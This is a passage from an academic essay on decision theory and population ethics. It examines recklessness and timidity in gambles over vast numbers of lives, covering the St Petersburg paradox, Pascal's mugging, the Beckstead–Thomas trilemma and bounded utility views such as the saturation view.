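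Bankman-Fried had rejected the Kelly rule for philanthropists in a 2020 Twitter thread. He considered a bet with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. Under the rule, someone with $100,000 would stake about $10,000, but he said he would stake more like $50,000. His reason was that problems such as tropical disease cost so much to solve that each extra dollar would do nearly as much good as the last.

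Constantin replies in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that large donors run out of good projects, so two billion dollars does less than twice as much good as one billion. This is a good reply about money, but it doesn't carry over to lives, because on the total view the billionth good life counts as much as the first.

Constantin also argues that staking everything looks best only because of winning streaks that have zero probability. But their probability reaches zero only in the limit. After 100 rounds it is 5.7 × 10⁻³⁰, and the prize is large enough to make up for this small probability. She describes the underlying question as whether vanishingly improbable outcomes should determine what we do.

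### How people handle repeated extinction risks

In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested how people weigh small gains against a repeated risk of losing all future gains. Participants made 100 choices between a safe and a risky lottery. The safe one paid 1p half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky one had a 47.5% chance of paying 10p, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of "extinction", after which they could earn nothing more.

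The final sample was 157 people. The 90 in the Keep condition kept whatever they had earned before extinction, and the 67 in the Lose condition lost those earnings too.

The best strategy in the Keep condition is to play safe for 56 rounds and then take the risky lottery for the remaining 44. A risky choice raises expected earnings in that round by 4.25p, from 0.5p to 4.75p, but carries a 5% chance of losing all future earnings. The risk is therefore worth taking once expected future earnings are below 85p (4.25p/0.05), which happens when fewer than 44 rounds remain after the current one. In the Lose condition, the best strategy is to start with more risky choices and become more cautious as there is more to lose.

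| | Keep | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of risky choices at round 50 | 47% | 10% |
| Share of participants who survived all 100 rounds | 23% | 57% |
| Expected survival under the best strategy | 10% | 67% |

Participants adjusted in the right direction, taking more risks over time in the Keep condition and fewer in the Lose condition. Maier and colleagues conclude that people were too cautious in the Keep condition. In the Lose condition, survival did not differ significantly from survival under the best strategy, although calculating that strategy requires a computer.

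The Lose condition is closer to Cowen's game because extinction wipes out earlier gains too. But the prize in the Lose condition stays at 10p however much a participant has earned, so someone maximising expected earnings eventually has reason to stop. In Cowen's game they never do, because the prize grows in proportion to the stake. The participants were also risking small bonuses, so the results show how well people handle this kind of calculation but are weak evidence of how they would value human survival.

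### The St Petersburg gamble with lives

Cowen's remark about nonexistence alluded to the St Petersburg paradox, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. In the standard game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of tosses. Unlike in Cowen's game, the player collects the prize when the run of tails ends.

Suppose that the prize is 2ⁿ good lives. The expected number of lives is

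½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit. A planner who maximises expected total welfare would give up her sure ten billion good lives to play. Yet the gamble has a 75% chance of producing no more than four lives, and only about one chance in 8.6 billion of producing more than ten billion. Whatever finite number of lives resulted, she would also prefer to trade them for another play.

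In the eighteenth century, Gabriel Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli proposed that extra money is worth less to someone who already has more. If the planner's utility is the square root of the number of lives, the gamble is worth only about 5.8 lives to her. But *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that larger prizes restore the problem. With prizes of 4ⁿ lives instead of 2ⁿ, her expected utility is again infinite.

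Perhaps no universe could hold enough people for the larger prizes. If the population could never exceed 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, the original gamble would be worth just 81 lives. But this lower value holds only if she is certain of the limit. The philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson point out that any chance above zero of a genuine, unlimited gamble still has infinite expected value.

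### Goodsell's conflict between principles

Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, uses prizes of this kind to challenge Anteriority, the earlier axiom that only each person's own prospect matters. He shows that it conflicts with dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to produce something at least as good as any given outcome, and more likely to do so for some outcome.

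In his example, God tosses a coin until it lands tails, counts the number of tosses, n, and then presses a red or a blue button at random. A representative of Saturn has arranged for the blue button to create 2ⁿ people on Saturn. The planner must choose which button will create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. We can suppose everyone created would have an equally good life.

| Planner's choice | Red pressed | Blue pressed |
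|---|---|---|
| Red button | 2ⁿ people on Jupiter | 2ⁿ people on Saturn |
| Blue button | Nobody | 2ⁿ people on each planet |

Her choice doesn't affect any possible person's chance of existing. The third person in line on Jupiter, for example, will exist only if there are at least two tosses and God presses the button she chose, which has a probability of 1/4 either way. Anteriority therefore makes the choices equally good. But the probabilities of each total number of people are different:

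| Planner's choice | 0 people | 2 people | 4 people | 8 people | 16 people, and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red button | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Blue button | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The only difference is that the red button gives a 1/2 chance of two people where the blue button gives a 1/2 chance of nobody. If two good lives are better than none, and it doesn't matter who lives them, dominance favours the red button.

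Expected value can't decide between the buttons, because both have an infinite expected number of lives. If the number of tosses were capped, the blue button would offer a small chance of a larger population than the red button could ever produce. The expected lives from that chance would exactly offset blue's 1/2 chance of leaving nobody, and red would no longer dominate blue.

Goodsell rejects Anteriority. In his example, the planner has to know which button Saturn's representative chose, although she cannot affect Saturn. Parfit objected to a version of the average view because it makes the welfare of the ancient Egyptians relevant to whether we should have children. Goodsell also argues that this objection is indecisive if unaffected people can matter in cases like his.

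He suggests a weaker axiom that applies only when finitely many people have a chance of existing. It is consistent with the other principles in his argument and is enough for the earlier derivation with a pool of a trillion people. But its supporters need a reason to accept it that doesn't also support the full axiom.

Even the weaker axiom conflicts with the total view and dominance if there is no limit to how well a life can go. Suppose Ann and Bob certainly exist, and a coin is tossed until it lands heads, on toss n. In the first prospect, each gets a welfare of 2ⁿ. In the second, another coin decides which of them gets 2ⁿ⁺¹, while the other gets 2. Both prospects give each person a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4 and so on. But the total is 2ⁿ⁺¹ in the first prospect and 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 in the second. So the second is better on the total view whatever n is, although it doesn't give Ann or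 Bob a better prospect.

Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, show that a similar conflict arises without adding up welfare or maximising expected value. They imagine two teams, each divided into infinitely many cohorts, with 2 people in the first, 16 in the second, 512 in the third and so on. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and n is the number of tosses. Under the first option, another coin toss picks one of the teams, and its nth cohort gets cake. Under the second, the cohort before the nth gets cake in both teams, or nobody does if n is 1. Each person has the same chance of cake under both options, yet the first always feeds more people. If n is 3, for example, the first option feeds 512 people and the second feeds 32.

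The two options give each person equally good prospects, so the version of ex ante Pareto that covers such cases implies that they are equally good. But the option that feeds more people is certain to turn out better. Hong and Russell prove that this conflict arises under weak assumptions about trading one person's good against another's and about compensating for risks. Buchak's risk-weighted rule and many rules that discount small probabilities satisfy their assumption about risk, so adopting one of these rules doesn't remove the conflict. However, the conflict requires infinitely many people, while the planner's trillion-life gamble does not.

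## Tiny chances of vast numbers of lives

The St Petersburg gamble has infinitely many possible prizes, but a finite series of trades can lead to an equally strange result. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. She accepts, and he offers 100 years at 99.8%. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value.

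| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 99.0% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

After 50,000 trades, she almost certainly dies that night. She could have stopped after ten, with a 99% chance of ten billion years. But each trade multiplied her expected years by 9.99, so she had no expected-value reason to stop. No single trade seems like the one to refuse, whereas Cowen's game is easy to refuse at the start because every round has a 49% risk of ruin.

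### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite payoff at that probability is better. Many authors call this fanaticism.
- Timidity: in some cases, no finite increase in a payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
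- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory is not timid, then on some definition of a slight drop in probability, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for it. Suppose a drop of a thousandth counts as slight. We can start with ten billion good lives for certain, lower the probability by a thousandth of its current value, and raise the number of lives until the new prospect is better according to the theory. Then we can do the same to the new prospect. After about 48,300 steps the probability is 10⁻²¹, and further steps bring it as close to zero as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

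Under Beckstead and Thomas's definition of "slight", the probability can't keep approaching some floor through slight drops without passing it. Once it is close enough to the floor, one slight drop reaches it and another goes below. On other definitions, the probability might seem able to keep falling without passing the floor.

For a planner who maximises expected value, recklessness is equivalent to having no upper limit on value. If value has no limit, then for any sure payoff x and any positive probability p, some payoff y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so a chance p of y has a higher expected value than x. On the total view, a 10⁻²¹ chance beats ten billion good lives if the prize is more than 10³¹ lives. Conversely, if no payoff is worth more than n times as much as x, then a chance of 1/n or less of any payoff is never better than getting x for certain. Buchak's risk-weighted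 rule is also reckless unless utility has an upper limit, because it gives small probabilities a weight above zero.

The devil could offer a similar series of trades involving suffering. Suppose someone faces a chance below 10⁻²¹ of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of suffering, and the devil repeatedly offers to divide the years by 10 in return for a slightly higher probability. Each trade seems an improvement, but after 50,000 of them she is certain to suffer for a year. On a negatively reckless theory, any finite amount of certain suffering is better than an arbitrarily small chance of some much greater finite amount. A negatively timid theory rejects at least one of the trades. Under expected value theory, that requires a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit, since further years of misery don't seem to become less bad. A planner could consistently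 accept recklessness about misery and reject it about flourishing.

### Pascal's mugging

Recklessness seems to make people easy to swindle. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version of it in 2009. They called it Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal life is worth any finite sacrifice. An unarmed mugger promises his victim an enormous benefit in return for money. In Bostrom's version, the victim first estimates how likely the mugger is to keep a promise, and the mugger then promises a benefit large enough to make up for the low probability.

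Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* describes a man who asks for pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. If the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion, paying him saves 1,000 people in expectation. If the chance is smaller, he can promise to save more people.

A planner could refuse every such offer if promising ten times as many lives always made the mugger at least ten times less credible, because larger promises would then never raise the expected value. But she mostly doubts that he can do magic at all. If he can save a quadrillion people, there is no obvious reason he couldn't save ten quadrillion, so the larger promise may be only slightly less credible. He can also name a number such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ in a few words, and it would be surprising if those words reduced his credibility by the same factor.

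She might reply that liars have a reason to name large numbers. That makes large promises more suspicious, but it doesn't guarantee that their probability falls in proportion to the number promised, however large it gets. A better argument for a proportional drop is that if one person controls the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position, so perhaps she should start with a probability of at most 1/N that she is that person. But this rule would require her to keep disbelieving despite very strong evidence. If N were 10¹⁰⁰, evidence that multiplied the probability by a trillion trillion would still leave it at 10⁻⁷⁶ at most.

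Kaczmarek's own solution distinguishes outlandish possibilities from merely improbable ones. In one of his cases, a warlord offers to release medicine that will save millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. He stipulates that this offer has the same expected value as the mugger's, but he would accept the warlord's offer and refuse the mugger's. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits our best understanding of the world, while a magical rescue would force us to abandon that understanding.

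He counts an outcome as outlandish only if a person has a tiny total credence in the theories under which it could occur. He first considers letting people ignore any possibility far enough from their picture of the world, but physicists disagree about what the world is like, and someone equally torn between two theories shouldn't ignore a disaster that only one of them allows.

This gives the mugger's victim a reason to refuse, but it brings back a probability threshold, this time for theories of the world. It also doesn't justify ignoring a small reduction in the risk of a pandemic or a nuclear war when making plans, because neither is outlandish.

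### Uncertainty about distant places

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson thinks we should accept recklessness, and some of his arguments don't assume expected value theory. One is the argument from small steps that the devil's trades illustrate. Another starts with a planner whose attitude to risk is the same at every scale, so that if she prefers a 1% chance of 1,000 lives to one life for certain, she also prefers a 1% chance of a million to 1,000 for certain. If she isn't reckless, there is some probability so low that she wouldn't give up a sure payoff for that chance of any multiple of it. There must then be a cut-off probability above which some finite multiple would be enough for her to take the gamble, and below which none would. Near the cut-off, a difference in probability of a trillionth of a percent could matter more than any number of lives. To avoid this, she would have to let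 her attitude to risk vary with the scale of the stakes.

A different argument relies on separability, the principle that uncertainty about distant places we can't affect shouldn't change our choices. *Tiny probabilities of great value* combines this principle with stochastic dominance, which favoured the red button in Goodsell's example.

Suppose the planner can create one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. Neither option dominates the other. Now suppose there is also a distant planet, which will have no inhabitants if the gamble would succeed. If the gamble would fail, it is equally likely to have any number from 1 to 10. The probabilities of each total are:

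| Option, including the distant planet | 1 life | Each number from 2 to 10 | 11 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain life | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Gamble | 9% | 9% | 10% |

The gamble dominates because it differs only in moving 1% of the probability from one life to 11. If the planet shouldn't affect her choice, the gamble must also be better without the planet. The same construction works at any probability as long as the gamble has the higher expected number of lives, so at one in a million, a prize of 1,000,001 lives is enough.

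The planner might answer that the planet does matter because she cares about the total number of people. Wilkinson's Indology argument targets this answer. It requires her uncertainty about faraway places to be independent of the gamble, so that learning about them wouldn't change her odds.

Here is an example. Suppose she doesn't know the value of everything she can't affect, measured in good lives minus bad ones. Some total is the most likely, and each further life in either direction is 0.01% less likely. She can save one person for certain or take a one-in-1,000 chance of saving N people. The gamble dominates if

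0.001 × (1 − 0.9999ᴺ) / 0.0001 ≥ 1,

which holds once N is at least 1,054.

Suppose she would refuse the gamble if she had no uncertainty about distant places. Then she would also refuse it if she investigated and learned the distant total, assuming that a known total makes no difference to her choice. So she would prefer the gamble now, although she knows she would refuse it whatever she found out. To avoid this, she must accept recklessness, give up stochastic dominance or let the distant total affect her choice.

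Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by either argument, for reasons involving infinite lotteries. He also mentions Christian Tarsney's permissive theory, which doesn't require any particular utility function and rules out an option only if another option stochastically dominates it.

In the example above, this theory requires her to take the one-in-1,000 gamble for 1,054 lives. But if the chance of success were one in 100,000, no number of lives would be large enough to make the gamble dominate, so she could refuse it. The cut-off is about one in 10,000, but it depends on what she gives up. If she could instead save 100 people for certain, the cut-off would be about one in 100.

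So the planner acts like an expected-value maximiser when probabilities are moderately small, without having to accept every gamble with a tiny chance of success. The cut-off depends on how uncertain she is, so it isn't arbitrary. The drawback is that her obligations here depend on her beliefs about distant galaxies. If she became more certain about them, she could refuse gambles that she previously had to accept.

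### Gambles better than all their own outcomes

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem with the St Petersburg gamble arises for every reckless theory, including those that don't use expected utility. Under a reckless theory, for any payoff x₀ there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain. There is also an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, an x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than x₂ for certain, and so on. These payoffs can be combined in a single gamble that pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on.

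This gamble is at least as good as a 1/8 chance of x₃ with nothing otherwise, which is better than x₂ for certain. The same reasoning applies to every other prize, so the gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes. Yet it seems obvious that if one prospect is better than every possible outcome of a second, it must be better than the second. By that principle, the gamble would be better than itself.

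As with the St Petersburg gamble, a reckless planner will exchange whatever she wins for a new ticket, even if the exchange costs a small fee. She is therefore certain to pay the fee and end up with a ticket no better than the one she started with.

Russell's objection is that separability, which makes recklessness look attractive, conflicts with stochastic dominance when a lottery can have infinitely many outcomes. In his example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, on toss n, and tosses a bonus coin once. The Full lottery creates 2ⁿ happy lives. Each of the two Short lotteries creates one happy life if the bonus coin lands one way and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 if it lands the other.

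| Bonus coin, number of tosses | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Short 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Short 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short 1 and Short 2 together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Taken alone, each Short lottery has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. A Full lottery has the same chances of creating two, four, eight, and so on, so it dominates each Short lottery. By separability, a pair of Full lotteries, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than a pair of Short lotteries in the same places. But the two pairs create the same total number of people in every case.

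A defender of recklessness can restrict separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and the distant-planet argument still works. Russell grants this but finds the situation unstable, because the general principles count against recklessness while restricted versions support it. The restriction also needs a justification, as Goodsell's weaker axiom does. If distant people are irrelevant because we can't affect them, it is hard to see why they should become relevant when a lottery has infinitely many outcomes.

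### Infinite payoffs and moral uncertainty

A reckless planner must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. For any tiny probability, some finite payoff at that probability is better than ten billion good lives for certain. An infinite number of good lives at the same probability is at least as good as that finite payoff, so it is also better than the ten billion. The same argument applies to any other finite good. With a slightly stronger dominance principle, Beckstead and Thomas show that the planner should prefer even the smallest increase in the probability of an infinite payoff to any finite benefit.

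This may make little practical difference today. A flourishing, long-lived civilisation is probably best placed to achieve an infinite payoff, if one is possible, so the planner would try to protect civilisation anyway. But her reasons would be strange. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to live for ever, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

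Recklessness could also lead to strange choices in the distant future. Suppose our descendants are almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible, and have to divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for such a payoff. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure would make them more confident that the search was hopeless, but they would continue until they were completely certain, which might never happen.

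A planner who finds all this unacceptable may still be unsure that recklessness is false. Some philosophers recommend handling moral uncertainty with expected utility, as we handle uncertainty about facts. Suppose she does this and also accepts any ranking that all the theories she finds possible agree on. Harsanyi's theorem then applies with moral theories in place of people, so her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If even one of those has no upper limit, the sum has none either, and she must be reckless no matter how little credence she gives that theory.

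Beckstead and Thomas suggest we could take this as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty. One alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most likely. A planner who did that could be timid, but she would give no weight to a rival theory she thought almost as likely.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. Smith's version is weaker because it permits us to ignore such probabilities but doesn't require it.

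The simplest version sets a threshold and ignores every outcome whose probability is below it. But how likely an outcome is depends on how finely we describe it. In the standing example, the gamble has a 60% chance of producing a trillion good lives. Those lives could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold. If the planner treats each of these ways as a separate outcome, she ignores them all and loses the main reason to take the gamble. Some versions avoid this by ignoring only the least probable outcomes, up to some total probability, but splitting one likely outcome into many unlikely ones can still change the verdict.

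Beckstead and Thomas formulate a better version, which they call tail discounting. The planner arranges each prospect's outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a small slice of probability at each end. She maximises expected value over the rest and uses the ends only to break ties. How finely she divides the outcomes no longer matters, because their order determines what she sets aside.

The threshold still causes problems. Under the rule, 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold are no better than one life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, then for any guaranteed number of lives, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough number is still better, although that gamble is hardly more acceptable than the ones the rule excludes.

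The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that people who ignore small probabilities are open to exploitation. Suppose a planner ignores probabilities below 1%, and a coin toss will decide whether she gets to make a choice. If the coin lands heads, she can save one person for certain or take a 1.5% chance of saving 1,000. Before the toss, the chance of saving 1,000 is at most 0.75%, so she ignores it and wants to save the one person. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to 1.5%, and she prefers the gamble. She can foresee this, so before the toss she would pay to have someone else save the one person if the coin lands heads. She would then have paid for a result she could have had for nothing by saving that person herself.

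She could avoid the loss by sticking to her original plan, but then she would have to act against her preferences after the toss. A reckless planner with a St Petersburg ticket could protect herself the same way, so vulnerability to exploitation doesn't clearly favour either side.

Small risks also add up. Suppose humanity ignores any risk below one in 1,000 and accepts a one-in-2,000 risk of extinction every year for some modest benefit. After 2,000 years, the chance that humanity has died out is about 63%. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson raised this kind of objection to ignoring small risks in 2020. The planner could apply her threshold to the whole series of risks, but she would need to know how long the series will be.

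### Small changes to large probabilities

A planner trying to prevent extinction will probably face a risk of, say, 30% that she can reduce very slightly. She will rarely have to choose between a sure benefit and a tiny chance of saving humanity. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) argues that people who dislike recklessness will also object to giving up a large, certain benefit for a very slight reduction in a large risk.

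Tail discounting doesn't help them. If the risk of extinction is 50%, neither extinction nor survival lies wholly in the tails, so the planner values a small reduction in that risk as she would under ordinary expected value theory. A utility function with a ceiling may not help either. If humanity will probably survive and have a future close to the ceiling, saving one more life adds almost no utility, and even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction may be worth more.

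Tarsney proves that any rule leads to circular preferences if it always favours the certain benefit when the change in probability is small enough. The proof makes two modest assumptions, that every outcome could be at least a little better and that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain.

Suppose the planner would always rather add one good life to every outcome than shift a thousandth of the probability from one outcome to another. She starts with 1,001 good lives in each of 1,000 equally likely states and can make a series of trades.

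| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | … | State 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 | … | 1,001 |
| After 1 trade | 1 | 1,002 | 1,002 | … | 1,002 |
| After 2 trades | 2 | 2 | 1,003 | … | 1,003 |
| After 1,000 trades | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | … | 1,000 |

Each trade adds a life in every state but one, where it removes 1,000. By her rule, every trade is an improvement. But after 1,000 trades, she has one fewer life in every state than she had at the start, so she also prefers the start to the end.

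Tarsney describes a rule that allows such circular preferences. It compares two prospects at each point from their worst results to their best, and ranks higher the one that does better at nearly every point, however badly it does at the rest. The rule always ranks a sure improvement above a sufficiently small reduction in the risk of extinction. If it ignored only differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵, a circle would take at least 10¹⁵ steps, so exploiting someone who followed the rule would be difficult in practice. Tarsney still considers circular preferences a serious drawback.

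Tarsney prefers to allow incomplete preferences. A planner might begin with no view about most of the trades, except that she prefers the start to the final result. Each time she trades, she commits to ranking the new prospect at least as high as the old one. She can accept 999 trades, but her commitments then require her to refuse the last. This policy protects her from the sure loss of one life, but it leaves her with a 99.9% chance of 999 lives and a 0.1% chance of 2,000, when she could have kept 1,001 for certain. Tarsney concedes that taking the policy this far might be unreasonable, but he doesn't think it is obviously irrational.

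## Limits on the value of additional lives

A planner can avoid recklessness by capping the total value of good lives, however many there are. She then becomes timid, because near the cap no number of additional lives can make up for a slightly lower probability of success.

### A utility function with a ceiling

A simple utility function for n good lives is

u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/K).

An empty future scores 0. As the number of good lives, n, grows, the score approaches 1 but never reaches it. The number K sets how quickly the score rises. K good lives score 0.63, and 5K score 0.993. While n is much smaller than K, the score is almost proportional to n. A future of n bad lives gets the same score as one of n good lives, but with a minus sign.

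If K is 10¹⁰, the sure ten billion good lives in the standing example score 1 − e⁻¹, or 0.63. A trillion good lives score almost exactly 1 and a trillion bad lives almost exactly −1, so the gamble scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.50 and the planner refuses it. If K is 10¹², the sure option scores only 0.01 and the gamble scores 0.5 × 0.63, or 0.32, so she accepts. She switches from refusing to accepting when K reaches about 14.4 billion.

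Neither version is reckless. If a gamble leads to extinction unless it succeeds, its score is below its chance of success, however large the prize. Such a gamble therefore can't beat the sure option if its chance of success is below 63% with K at ten billion, or below about 1% with K at a trillion.

Nobody knows how to set K. We could ask the planner what chance of an unlimited number of good lives, with extinction otherwise, she would consider as good as ten billion good lives for certain. An answer of 63% would imply that K is ten billion, and an answer of 1% that it is about a trillion. But this method only returns the preferences she started with, as it does for m, the badness of misery. To use the formula as a guide, she needs an independent reason to think that extra lives start to matter less at one number rather than another.

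### Less valuable lives or more cautious choices

A planner might adopt this curve because she thinks the second trillion good lives add less value than the first. Or she might think they add just as much, but that she should be cautious when she gambles with them. Russell treats these as separate ways to reject recklessness, one about what is good and the other about how to weigh risks. He adds that they are hard to tell apart unless we can measure value independently of choices between gambles.

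The difference between valuing extra lives less and being cautious about risk matters when lives compete with other values. Suppose the planner could add a second trillion good lives for certain, but only by committing a serious injustice. If the extra lives have almost no value, she has little reason to consider it. If they are as valuable as the first trillion and she is only cautious about risk, she cannot refuse on grounds of risk, because the outcome is certain.

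The claim that repetition makes lives less valuable and the claim that caution is warranted also need different arguments, because evidence for one does not support the other. Avoiding recklessness also requires extreme caution, because a utility function that rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit, such as a square root, still leads to reckless gambles.

Applying this curve to total welfare conflicts with ex ante Pareto whichever claim she makes, just as applying the tenth root did. The curve doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion either, because it leaves the ranking of risk-free outcomes unchanged.

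### Variety and repetition

The most developed recent argument for a ceiling appeals to variety. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Tarsney, compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In one, people lead very good lives that differ in almost every way. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first world and lives the same life. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, but most population views imply the opposite. Raising everyone in the varied world to the welfare of its best-off member would make it better. If only the number of people at each level of welfare matters, the world of copies is exactly as good as this improved world, and therefore better than the varied world as it was.

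MacAskill also appeals to what we want within a single life. Given an extraordinarily long life, most people would choose many different wonderful experiences over endlessly repeating the single best one, even if they could never be bored. Achievements are similar, since reaching the South Pole for the first time seems to matter more than reaching it for the thousandth. MacAskill considers whether we prefer variety only because it helps us learn and explore, or only because it hedges against uncertainty about what is valuable, and he doesn't think these reasons fully account for the preference.

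His theory places all possible kinds of experience on a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up a small area. Further experiences of a similar kind add less and less light, and the brightness of each area has an upper limit. The value of a world is the total brightness of its good experiences minus that of its bad ones. If the landscape is finite, its total brightness is also limited.

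A simplified version shows how high this ceiling might be. Suppose each kind of life has its own curve, with K at ten billion. Ten billion lives of one kind score 0.63, but ten billion spread evenly over 100 kinds score 0.995. If the lives in the standing example are also spread evenly over 100 kinds, the gamble scores 31.6 and the planner accepts it. The more kinds of good life there are, the closer she comes to adding up lives. Variety may therefore justify a ceiling that rules out the most reckless gambles, but it gives little reason to set the ceiling so low that she refuses the trillion-life gamble.

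The argument's basic premise is also hard to defend. It implies that the billionth copy's life matters less because of people she will never meet, even though she enjoys it as much as the first copy enjoys hers. MacAskill acknowledges that he chose parts of the theory's structure to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

A limit on how much good one person's life can contain would not by itself put a ceiling on the value of additional lives. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic argument that extra years have limited value, but even if he is right, the limit applies to each person separately. A trillion people can still have a trillion times as much good between them as one person, so a planner can accept the limit and still add up the value of every life.

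### Ceilings without floors

Most of these arguments are less convincing when applied to suffering. A planner may think a million copies of a happy life are less valuable than a million different happy lives, but few people would think torture matters less because many others have suffered it in the same way.

A floor on value also encourages extreme risk-taking. With K at ten billion, 100 billion bad lives score −0.99995. A gamble with a 99.99% chance of more bad lives than that, however many, and a 0.01% chance of nobody at all scores no worse than −0.9999. The planner would therefore choose the gamble over the certainty of 100 billion bad lives.

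She could keep the ceiling and remove the floor, so that n bad lives score −n/K. The next table applies this change to the running example.

| K | Sure option | Gamble with a floor | Gamble without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 0.63 | 0.50 | −9.4 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.095 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 10¹² | 0.010 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 10¹³ | 0.0010 | 0.048 | 0.047 |

Without a floor, the planner accepts the gamble only if K is above about 184 billion. When K is 100 billion, she considers the gamble worse than certain extinction, although she would accept it with a floor.

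Without the floor, she is reckless about misery. Suppose K is a trillion. No number of good lives can score more than 1, but a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁸ bad lives lowers the expected value by 1. She would choose certain extinction over a future that carried this risk, even if every other possible outcome was a paradise of unlimited size. Some people will accept this more readily than recklessness about flourishing, but it means that speculative risks of vast suffering could determine almost everything she does.

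She faces a further problem if she scores good and bad lives separately instead of first subtracting the bad from the good. Suppose one life in every thousand is bad and K is still a trillion. In a future of 10¹⁵ lives, the good lives score almost 1 and the trillion bad ones score −1. Extinction would be better than any larger future with the same proportions, even though 999 of every thousand people in it would have good lives.

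Forethought's theory scores good and bad experiences separately but applies the same kind of limit to both. MacAskill admits that its implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept, but argues that any view that avoids recklessness will have similar ones.

### Refusing vast gains

A planner close to the ceiling turns down enormous improvements to avoid tiny losses. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change it so that a win usually saves 10,000 but has a 1% chance of saving only 999, which seems clearly better. The next change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998, and further changes follow the same pattern.

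With K at ten billion, the planner accepts the first nine changes. A win then usually saves a trillion lives and occasionally saves 991. The tenth change would raise the large prize to ten trillion lives and lower the small one to 990. She refuses it, even though the large prize is 99 times as likely as the small one. This is because the extra nine trillion lives would add less than 10⁻⁴⁴ to her expected utility, while losing one life from the small prize would subtract 10⁻¹³.

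A defender of the ceiling might say that nobody should expect a single enormous prize to outweigh every slight loss of probability. That defense is harder to make here, because the likely outcome is a gain of nine trillion lives and the unlikely one is a loss of only one.

The problem also arises when the probabilities are not small. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The heads prize can be raised to 10⁸⁰ years, but only by adding a second to the misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the person tossing the coin should refuse the change.

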